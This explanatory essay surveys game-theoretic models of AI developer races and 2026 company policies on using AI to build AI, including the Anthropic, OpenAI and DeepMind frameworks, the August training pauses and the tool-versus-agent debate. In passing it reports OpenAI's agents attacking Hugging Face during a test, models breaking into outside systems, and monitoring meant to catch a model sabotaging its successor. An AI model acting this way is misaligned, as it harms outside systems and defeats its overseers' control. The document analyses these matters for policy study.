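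Without such an agreement, a company that adopted Scientist AI would be under pressure to relax the system's training rule. If the company offered customers two versions and kept the one they liked better, it would already be selecting the system for its effects on people, even if it never connected the system to a robot or gave it a goal.

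## A game-theoretic model of developers racing to be first

How close a developer's rivals are may affect how long it keeps a restriction that puts it at a disadvantage. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a small mathematical model of this idea. Many later models of AI competition build on or respond to it.

### Trading safety for speed

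In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

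Any team receives 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the team's "enmity" towards its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

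### How much safety the leader can afford

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up has two options:

- It can accept defeat, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader's AI is safe with probability *s*.
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It then wins, and its AI is safe with a probability of almost *s* − Δ.

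The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, capped at 1, since any more would prompt the runner-up to overtake and any less would add needless risk. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the leading team.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.4 without being overtaken, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The runner-up would get 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by accepting defeat, and no more than 0.2 by overtaking. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's highest safe choice against being overtaken falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The runner-up loses in both cases, but the leader cuts its precautions because it could otherwise be overtaken.

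### More teams and better information

To compare whole races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random, with every value from 0 to a maximum of *μ* equally likely. A high *μ* means skill matters much more than cutting corners. The table shows results from their formulas for races with *μ* = 4 and an enmity of 1, where *n* is the number of teams.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety, up to 1 | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
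|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | *μ*/(*en*) | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability, *x* | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | 23% | 45% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. In that case, if *μ* is 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

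Surprisingly, the winner in the two-team example is more likely to cut corners when capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, but the strongest team wins, so the winner cuts corners only if every team is weak. In the example, this means both capabilities are below 2, which happens 25% of the time. When capabilities are public, the winner cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close behind. In the example, this means a gap of less than 1, which happens 44% of the time.

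Public information about capabilities can be safer than private information. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* = 0.5, the risk is 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when they are private. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, so that a team with a lower score sometimes wins. They find that public information is more dangerous only when a small lead almost decides the race. Otherwise, a team gains less by cutting corners, and the benefit of learning that one side is far ahead outweighs the danger of learning that the two are close. Without luck, their model gives the same safety level for the leader as the 2013 model.

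### The price of each restriction

Both restrictions on a first AGI trade some capability for safety, so the model can show when a developer would keep them. Suppose that withholding self-improvement raises the leading team's safety from 0.1 to 0.4 and reduces its speed by 0.3. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.2 is just large enough for the team to keep the restriction. If the rival halves that lead, the highest safety level the team can maintain falls to 0.2, and it has to drop the restriction or weaken it a lot.

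How much safety precautions slow a developer matters as much as the size of its lead. If the same precautions slowed the leader half as much, it could choose twice as much safety without falling behind, or 0.8 in the original example. A developer with a small lead might therefore keep a restriction that slows it only slightly, but abandon one that slows it a lot.

In the model, a team's precautions set it back once. Withholding self-improvement may set a team back further the longer it lasts, because AI that helps with AI research makes every later step faster. Even a large lead could therefore mean little once AI is good at designing AI. Suppose the leader withholds self-improvement and has 12 months of work left, while its rival has 18. If self-improvement lets the rival work 1.5 times as fast, they finish together, and if it doubles the rival's speed, the rival wins by three months.

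Limiting a system to answering questions may be less of a disadvantage during the race, because the system can still help its developers design the next one. Most of the disadvantage comes after the race, when the winner has an AGI that can't act and the runner-up may be about to build one that can. The 2013 model omits this because it assumes that the first AI determines everything that follows.

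A race can also make a temporary restriction less useful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing would shorten the time available for alignment research and draw resources away from it.

### If the winner doesn't take everything

Developers have less reason to cut corners if coming second is tolerable. An article in Lawfare argues that the race has no finish line, at least in military AI, where capabilities keep accumulating. It adds that rivals quickly copy new methods and that AI products have few of the network effects that would keep customers with the first company. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models competing countries and finds that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller or when there is moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

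Developers could agree to make losing less bad. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds to the 2013 model a promise to share the winnings. In the earlier example, suppose the winner of a safe race must give the other team 0.1. The leader can then raise its safety level from 0.4 to 0.6 without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake, because the runner-up gets 0.36 whether it accepts defeat (0.6 × 0.6) or overtakes (0.4 × 0.9).

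But Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that firms race once the market exceeds a critical size, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. They also find that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts the industry from safety towards speed. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that competing firms may also wait too long, each hoping to learn from a rival's experience with a risky system.

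*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to modelling a limit on self-improvement. It covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. During this period AI speeds up AI research, and each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. In the model, three racing laboratories reach the end of the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%.

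These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose other values to fit them. The comparisons between policies are more informative. If one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Requiring every laboratory to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, without limiting its speed, lowers the risk only from 75% to about 54%. The White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits, likewise does not slow the race in the model. If only one developer withheld self-improvement, it would therefore achieve much less than a rule that bound everyone.

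However, restraint may delay a laboratory less than it sounds. In Gan's model, a laboratory that halves the share of its computing power used for research finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is only about four months because the laboratory's total computing power keeps growing, though that could still decide a close race.

### Watching rivals and responding to them

In the 2013 model, each team chooses once and can't react to what the others do. Real developers can slow down, see whether a rival follows, and speed up again if it doesn't. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can each stop for good. When the danger is high compared with the profit from continuing, each firm would rather stop if the other does too. If each can immediately see the other stop, neither goes beyond a certain point, because each knows that if it stops, the other will too.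 If a firm takes too long to learn that the other has stopped, both may continue until disaster is certain.

Firms that trust each other enough almost always stop, but if each thinks its rival may be a fanatic that will never stop, both race to disaster. At moderate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make the outcome worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

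The second model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets the firms pause and resume. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only while the most advanced AI is ahead of it. The firms race if the danger is low and keep pace with safety research if it is high. In between, either outcome is possible. Hiding new capabilities until release makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival responds.

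The 2013 result that information is dangerous still holds when teams choose only once, because knowing that a rival is close gives them a reason to cut corners. But if teams can respond to each other, seeing that a rival has slowed down gives them a reason to slow down too.

Rivals could check more easily whether a developer had limited its AI to answering questions than whether it was withholding self-improvement. Anyone who uses a product can see whether it takes actions, but a laboratory can let its AI work on the next model without outsiders noticing. A developer would therefore find it hard to prove that it was withholding self-improvement, and its rivals would have less reason to do the same. But a company could still sell an oracle to the public while running agents privately.

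### If the danger falls on the risk-taker

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster harms every team equally. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) assume instead that an unsafe developer risks only its own gains. In their model, pairs of developers race through many rounds. An unsafe developer works *v* times as fast as a safe one, but has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out everything it has gained. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more.

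Suppose cutting corners on safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and the prize for winning is very large. If every developer cuts corners, prizes arrive 1.5 times as often, but a developer keeps its prize only with probability 1 − *p*. Developers as a group are therefore better off being safe if 1.5(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or *p* is above 0.33.

An individual developer faces a different calculation. If its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a safe developer gets half the prize or nothing, an average of one-quarter. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize or half of it, an average of three-quarters, and gets it 1.5 times as often if it avoids a setback. Safety pays only if *p* is above 0.78. This gives three zones:

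| Chance of a setback | What is best for developers as a group | What developers do | Effect of regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe development | Unsafe development | Harmful, because it delays the benefits |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe development | Unsafe development | Helpful |
| Above 0.78 | Safe development | Safe development | None |

The general boundaries are 1 − 1/*v* and 1 − 1/(3*v*). Han and colleagues report that these do not change when racing developers share the setback. If AGI is a long way off, the income from each round matters more than the final prize, and developers act safely over a wider range.

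Under the model's formulas, if self-improvement made a developer ten times as fast, unsafe development would be best for developers as a group unless the chance of a setback exceeded 90%. This odd result arises because the model counts only the developers' own gains and losses. A regulator who also counted the effects on everyone else would want to intervene at a much lower risk.

People may not behave as these models assume. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a country that is behind won't use a risky technology until it catches up, as long as the rivalry is moderate or the country isn't very capable. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people who were losing a simulated race tended to take more risks. Its main findings were exploratory, and the participants risked only their own winnings, so the experiment is weak evidence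 about how a laboratory would treat a danger to everyone. Still, it suggests that a developer with a large lead can't count on its rivals to give up.

### Whether AI development has to be a race

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, questions whether developers would gain by racing at all. She compares three simple games in which two players each decide whether to build something, and building lowers the builder's payoff by 1. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds weapons alone takes 10 from the other. In a "suicide race", building by either player destroys everything, and both lose 10. In the third game, building causes this disaster half the time and otherwise works like the arms race.

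| One player's average payoff | Neither builds | Only this player builds | Only the other builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | +9 | −10 | −1 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| 50% chance of disaster | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

In the arms race, each player does better by building, whatever the other does, while in the suicide race neither should ever build. At a 50% chance of disaster, each player does best by copying the other, so two players who expected restraint from each other would both hold back. With these payoffs, a player should always build if the chance of disaster is below 45%, copy the other player between 45% and 90%, and never build above 90%. Grace stresses that the numbers are invented. She argues that a developer who thinks AGI is very dangerous can't assume that racing is in its interest just because others are building.

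Grace also built a spreadsheet in which safety research partly carries over to rivals, whereas in the 2013 model a losing team's precautions are worthless. In one case, a developer faces a rival that spends everything on speed, and unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom. If the developer spends everything on safety, it has no chance of winning, but half its safety work benefits the rival. This is its best choice because a fairly safe AI built by the rival is worth more to it than an even chance of building an unsafe one itself.

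This argument works for alignment research, which a developer can publish, but not for the restrictions themselves. A developer that withholds self-improvement from its own AGI does not make a rival's AGI safer, unless it uses the delay to learn something the rival will adopt.

Restraint does not always need a treaty, either. Grace points out that countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of people, even though these might have made them more competitive, and to her knowledge they did not explicitly coordinate. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, a 2026 post, she distinguishes how people behave from what would benefit them. If cities competed to drag the largest wooden horse through their gates without knowing whether it held treasure or enemy soldiers, their competition would not show that a city was wise to join in.

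Grace accepts that holding back may not make sense if a rival is racing by mistake. In her third game, a player who knows that the other will build does better by building too, even at a 50% chance of disaster. The outcome can therefore depend on the more optimistic player. If one developer puts the chance of disaster at 20%, it will build whatever its rival does. If the rival knows this, it will build too, even if it puts the chance at 50%.

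A restriction that made AGI safer could also lead developers to build it when they would otherwise have held back. Suppose that AGI has a 50% chance of causing disaster and two developers are holding back. If they discover that withholding self-improvement would lower the chance to 20%, each does better by building, whatever the other does. Each AGI would be less dangerous, but the world would face a risk that the developers had been avoiding.

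## How AI companies have limited the use of AI to build AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the leading AI developers, already use their models to help build the next ones. Each has published a policy on when this becomes dangerous. The best available evidence on whether a developer with competitors would withhold self-improvement comes from those policies and from what the companies did in 2026 as AI took over more of their research.

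### The Beijing red line

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and signed a statement listing several "red lines" for AI development. The first is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This applies to new AI systems of similar or greater ability as well as exact copies, so it covers an AI that designs its successor.

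The rule requires approval, but the person approving need not be confident of the AI's goals. A laboratory complies if its AI proposes a better training method and an engineer approves the training run, even if the engineer can't explain why the method works. The button in Yudkowsky's controlled ascent had the same weakness. The statement also isn't binding, because its signatories could only ask companies and governments to respect it.

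### Where the three policies put the danger

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. OpenAI must then protect the model with stronger security.

OpenAI's "Critical" level is reached if either an AI system outperforms human research scientists or progress runs at five times its 2024 pace for several months. At that pace, an advance like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to its successor o3 would take about four weeks. At this level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Of all the rules in the three policies, this one comes closest to withholding self-improvement.

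A company that relied on the second test would stop late. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would build about three generations of models before it had to stop. The first test could apply sooner, if OpenAI recognised that it had built a superhuman researcher. OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI announces the change and judges that the overall risk of severe harm does not meaningfully increase. OpenAI has been revising the framework since August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

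Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has two levels. A model reaches the lower level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the higher level when it could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Google DeepMind (2025) recommends particularly strong security at these levels, to keep such models from spreading before society can adapt to the pace of development. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added that it would review the safety case, a detailed argument that the risks are manageable, before large-scale internal use of such a model. A rule that applied only to public releases would come too late, because a company could build a great deal with a model before releasing it. But *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by frontierrisk, notes that the company still relies on its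 own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a threshold that it can reach in two ways, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The first is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for its models to improve twice as fast, making two years' progress in one. This doubling counts only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and progress seems likely to speed up even more if the trend continues.

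Suppose a company's models would gain 10 points a year on an ability index without help from AI. To meet the second test, they would have to gain 20 points in a year, with much of the difference coming from AI. Extra gains from hiring more people or buying more computers would not count. Doubling each researcher's output would not be enough either, because the models might still gain only 13 points if experiments had to wait for computing power.

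| Policy and level | What the AI can do or has done | What the company must or plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer | Strengthen security |
| OpenAI, Critical | Outperforms human research scientists, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, lower level | Has substantially sped up AI progress | Strengthen security and review safety before large-scale internal use |
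| Google DeepMind, higher level | Could do the work of any team improving AI, at similar cost | The same, with even stronger security |
| Anthropic | Could replace all its researchers, or has helped double the pace of progress | Increase monitoring, security research and testing, and report the results |

Most of these measures are meant to stop outsiders from stealing a model or to catch the model misbehaving. Security makes it harder for a rival to copy a model that can do AI research, but the company that owns the model can still use it for that research.

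### What Anthropic changed about pausing

Anthropic's policy used to be stricter. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause if the measures were not ready.

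That policy had two levels for AI research. A model would reach the first if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the second if it could dramatically accelerate progress. At the first level, Anthropic had to identify the main risks from models pursuing bad goals and explain how it had reduced them. This requirement was fairly close to the original proposal to withhold self-improvement, but it took effect only after the AI could do an entry-level researcher's job.

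By early 2026 the first level had become hard to apply. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but said that ruling this out confidently was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it wanted. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), under which it publishes safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks. The new version separates the measures Anthropic plans to take by itself from stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic keeps a narrower commitment to delay development, which lapses if it does not have a significant lead over its competitors.

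Anthropic (2026) explained that a single company might be unable to meet the old requirements for the most capable models, and argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The employee who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast". But he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments.

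In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on his AI blog, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had replaced firm barriers with arguments that seemed reasonable to the company. He still thought abandoning the commitment openly was more honest than quietly breaking it later.

In April, Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit, as it always could. The old commitment was useful because it let rivals and the public know when Anthropic would have to pause. The new commitment depends on having a lead, as the leader's safety level does in the 2013 race model, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The commitment is therefore likely to lapse when the race is close.

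### How much of the research AI does

Most figures on the automation of AI research come from the companies themselves. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May. In September, Anthropic announced that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led.

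OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still choose what to research. The company calculated that its agents did three days' work for every day its human researchers worked (Kahn, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, 2026). But a person had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, 2026). OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

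The intern sounds a lot like the assistant in OpenAI's definition of High capability. Even if OpenAI classified the intern as High, the framework would only require the company to guard it better and wouldn't require the company to use it less.

Independent evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic gave it access to internal data and staff for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the speedup, and thought AI was responsible for most of it by October 2026. Human researchers remained in control and used the models mainly as assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would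 soon matter more.

| Measure | Figure | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged at Anthropic that Claude wrote, May 2026 | Over 80% | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's AI research that Claude "led", August 2026 | 26% | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
| Work done by OpenAI's agents for each day of human research | 3 days | OpenAI |
| Productivity of staff using Anthropic's best internal model | About 12 times what it would be without AI | Employees' own estimates, gathered by METR |
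| Anthropic's rate of progress compared with the rate before October 2025 | 1.9 times | METR, using Anthropic's data |

The two figures that METR gathered are far apart. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, but both figures could be roughly right. If AI made half of the work in building a model 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole job would take 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54%, of the original time, making progress about 1.8 times as fast. Because progress depends on the slowest parts of the research, the share of code written or tasks led by AI is weak evidence of how close a company is to an intelligence explosion.

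METR found no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further, but it couldn't publish much of its reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In remarks included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that revealing what was driving the acceleration would give other developers a roadmap. That is a reasonable argument for secrecy, but the secrecy leaves outsiders relying on METR's judgement about whether the loop of AI building AI will sustain itself.

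### How Anthropic reached its threshold

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) put the company's acceleration at less than twofold. The company was fairly confident that AI had not caused the faster progress of 2025, but it thought AI was a key reason the faster trend had continued. In September, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement).

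METR disagreed with the August report on how close Anthropic was to its threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by then. Using figures from the unredacted report, it calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

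A figure of 1.97 is so close to the threshold of two that no available measurement could show whether the true value was above or below it. METR's later estimate of 1.9 had a confidence interval that extended well to either side of two. If the old commitment to pause had depended on this number, Anthropic would have had to decide whether to pause when the evidence supported either choice.

Zinner compared the stock market flotation documents in which the company announced its decision. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. The next day the company announced that it had met the threshold, based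 on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

Including expected progress makes sense, because an acceleration shows up in benchmark scores only after the research that caused it. However, Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much it expected them to speed up its research, so outsiders could not check its forecast.

Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop using Claude in research. Its policy calls for "eyes on everything", meaning that the company records critical development work and uses AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. The company also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment, including attempts to examine their internal workings. These measures might catch a model sabotaging its successor, but they do not require Anthropic to be confident of the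 model's goals before letting it help design one.

### The training pauses of August 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both interrupted some training in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for strengthening safeguards throughout training: the company's agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face during a test in July, and early evidence suggested that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. For two weeks, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning it was using to prepare its latest models for release, a stage in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

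On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards at that level during development as well as before release, so the policy did affect how OpenAI could build a model. But it was triggered by Astra's ability to find and exploit security flaws, not its ability to do AI research. Constantin reports that the company's new monitoring increased the computing power it needed by about 20%, a substantial increase that OpenAI accepted while its rivals were close.

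Anthropic announced its own measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post dated 31 August. It halted external cybersecurity tests and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Like OpenAI, it was dealing with models that had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Neither company stopped all training in August or intended its pause to last until researchers had solved alignment.

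OpenAI imposed a broader pause on tool use in September and has since made some precautions routine. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes safety reviews between stages of development, training without live internet access, and monitoring of all internal use of models with tools. These precautions affect how a new model is trained and where it can act, but they still allow an approved model to help with research. OpenAI also held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model.

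### Calls for a slower pace

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked AI companies to give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. He also asked governments and industry to control the pace of AI together, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access, and has since begun working with such evaluators. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call for a slower pace, while President Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

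Later that month, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Neither the accord nor Amodei's essay required companies to keep AI out of their research.

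Amodei went further on 30 November in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), announcing that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if not satisfied with its progress on safety. The company is also moving more than 100 people to safety work, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

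This delay resembles controlled ascent more than the August pauses do, because Anthropic is holding back a successor while it works on security and alignment. But smaller-scale research continues, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged this would make up for some of the lost time. At twice its former pace, Anthropic would lose at most 12 weeks' worth of progress at the old rate in a six-week delay, less than a quarter of the 52 extra weeks' worth it would gain in a year.

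Amodei regards six weeks as a substantial concession because rivals are so close. Investors did not seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although other news may have contributed. A longer delay, or one in which rivals overtook the company, would be a harder test of investors' support.

Amodei hopes that restraint will spread through a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a good practice and others copy it to attract staff and customers. OpenAI's pledge to match Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators is some evidence for this. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company that stays at the front to set an example also gives its rivals a reason to race towards superintelligence. Amodei accepts that a company in second place can still set an example, though with less influence, so his argument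 doesn't show that Anthropic has to keep pace with the leader.

Hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limiting how much more intelligent than people AI should become. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by "perplexity", or how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one-quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a better predictor has a lower one. Such a limit would have an advantage over a ban on self-modification because it would apply whether the improvement came from people, AI or more computers. But perplexity does not measure a model's goals, and a model could become better at research without becoming better at predicting text.

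| Step taken in 2026 | What the company did or had to do | What it only asked for or promised |
|---|---|---|
| August pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | Stopped some reinforcement learning for a few weeks | |
| Amodei's September essay | Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators | A slower pace across the industry |
| White House accord | Nothing enforceable | Internal controls and outside auditors |
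| Amodei's November essay | Anthropic delayed one pretraining run | Laws on testing, speed limits and pace |
| OpenAI's November proposal | Published its own perplexity over time | Shared limits on superintelligence |

### Whether any developer has withheld AI from AI research

None of the three companies has kept AI out of its research until it was confident of the AI's goals, and Anthropic and OpenAI have moved the other way. Anthropic's recent acceleration came largely from models it had not released, so rules on public access would not have prevented it. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, has criticised the company because a separate framework it wrote to comply with regulation has no binding rules on internal use.

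The remaining restriction, that people should stay involved, is weaker. In its 2 November filing, Anthropic said it did not expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build new generations of models without meaningful human oversight or understanding. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, the company was considering changing its policy to preserve human control. Amodei's proposed laws would include a speed limit, binding on his rivals too, to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

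Keeping people involved comes close to what the Beijing signatories asked for, and it could stop an AI from starting a series of unapproved improvements. This safeguard becomes less useful as the AI does more of the work that people are supposed to understand. Anthropic warned investors that its use of Claude could make parts of the company's research "difficult for any individual or group of humans to understand and control".

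## How question-answering systems were given the ability to act

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it could only reply in text. Less than four months later, OpenAI began letting it browse the web, run code and use other companies' services. By 2026 the leading developers were selling agents that could carry out long tasks with little supervision. No developer has tried an oracle in the full sense, but this shift is the closest anyone has come to testing whether companies would keep an AI to answering questions, which people had been arguing about for a decade.

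### Karnofsky's case for tools

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) criticised the institute for assuming that an AGI would be an agent. Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought an AGI could be a "tool" like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and ask again, and the program has no reason to trick anyone into taking a particular road.

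In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent begin with the same calculation, which finds the action that would best achieve some aim according to a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool describes it to the user, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows, they can leave out the instructions to act. Karnofsky believed that nearly all existing software allowed this.

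The oracles that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom studied might have goals of their own, so they had to be confined. Karnofsky expected a tool to have no goals, so it might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong answer first, but it would not deceive anyone on purpose. He trusted such a tool more than an agent with carefully designed goals. He put the chance of disaster from such an agent above 90%, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument that it was Friendly, because nobody would have tested the theory before relying on it. He thought a tool AGI would let people test the theory safely.

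Karnofsky also thought a tool would not have to act as an agent to get more data or improve itself, though both seem to require it. The tool could recommend collecting the data and explain why. Developers could let it improve itself for a set number of rounds, then stop the process and have a better tool.

### What a tool would have to do

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, called the proposal a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle", a name that combines both restrictions. He accepted that it might be the best design, but not that it would be simple.

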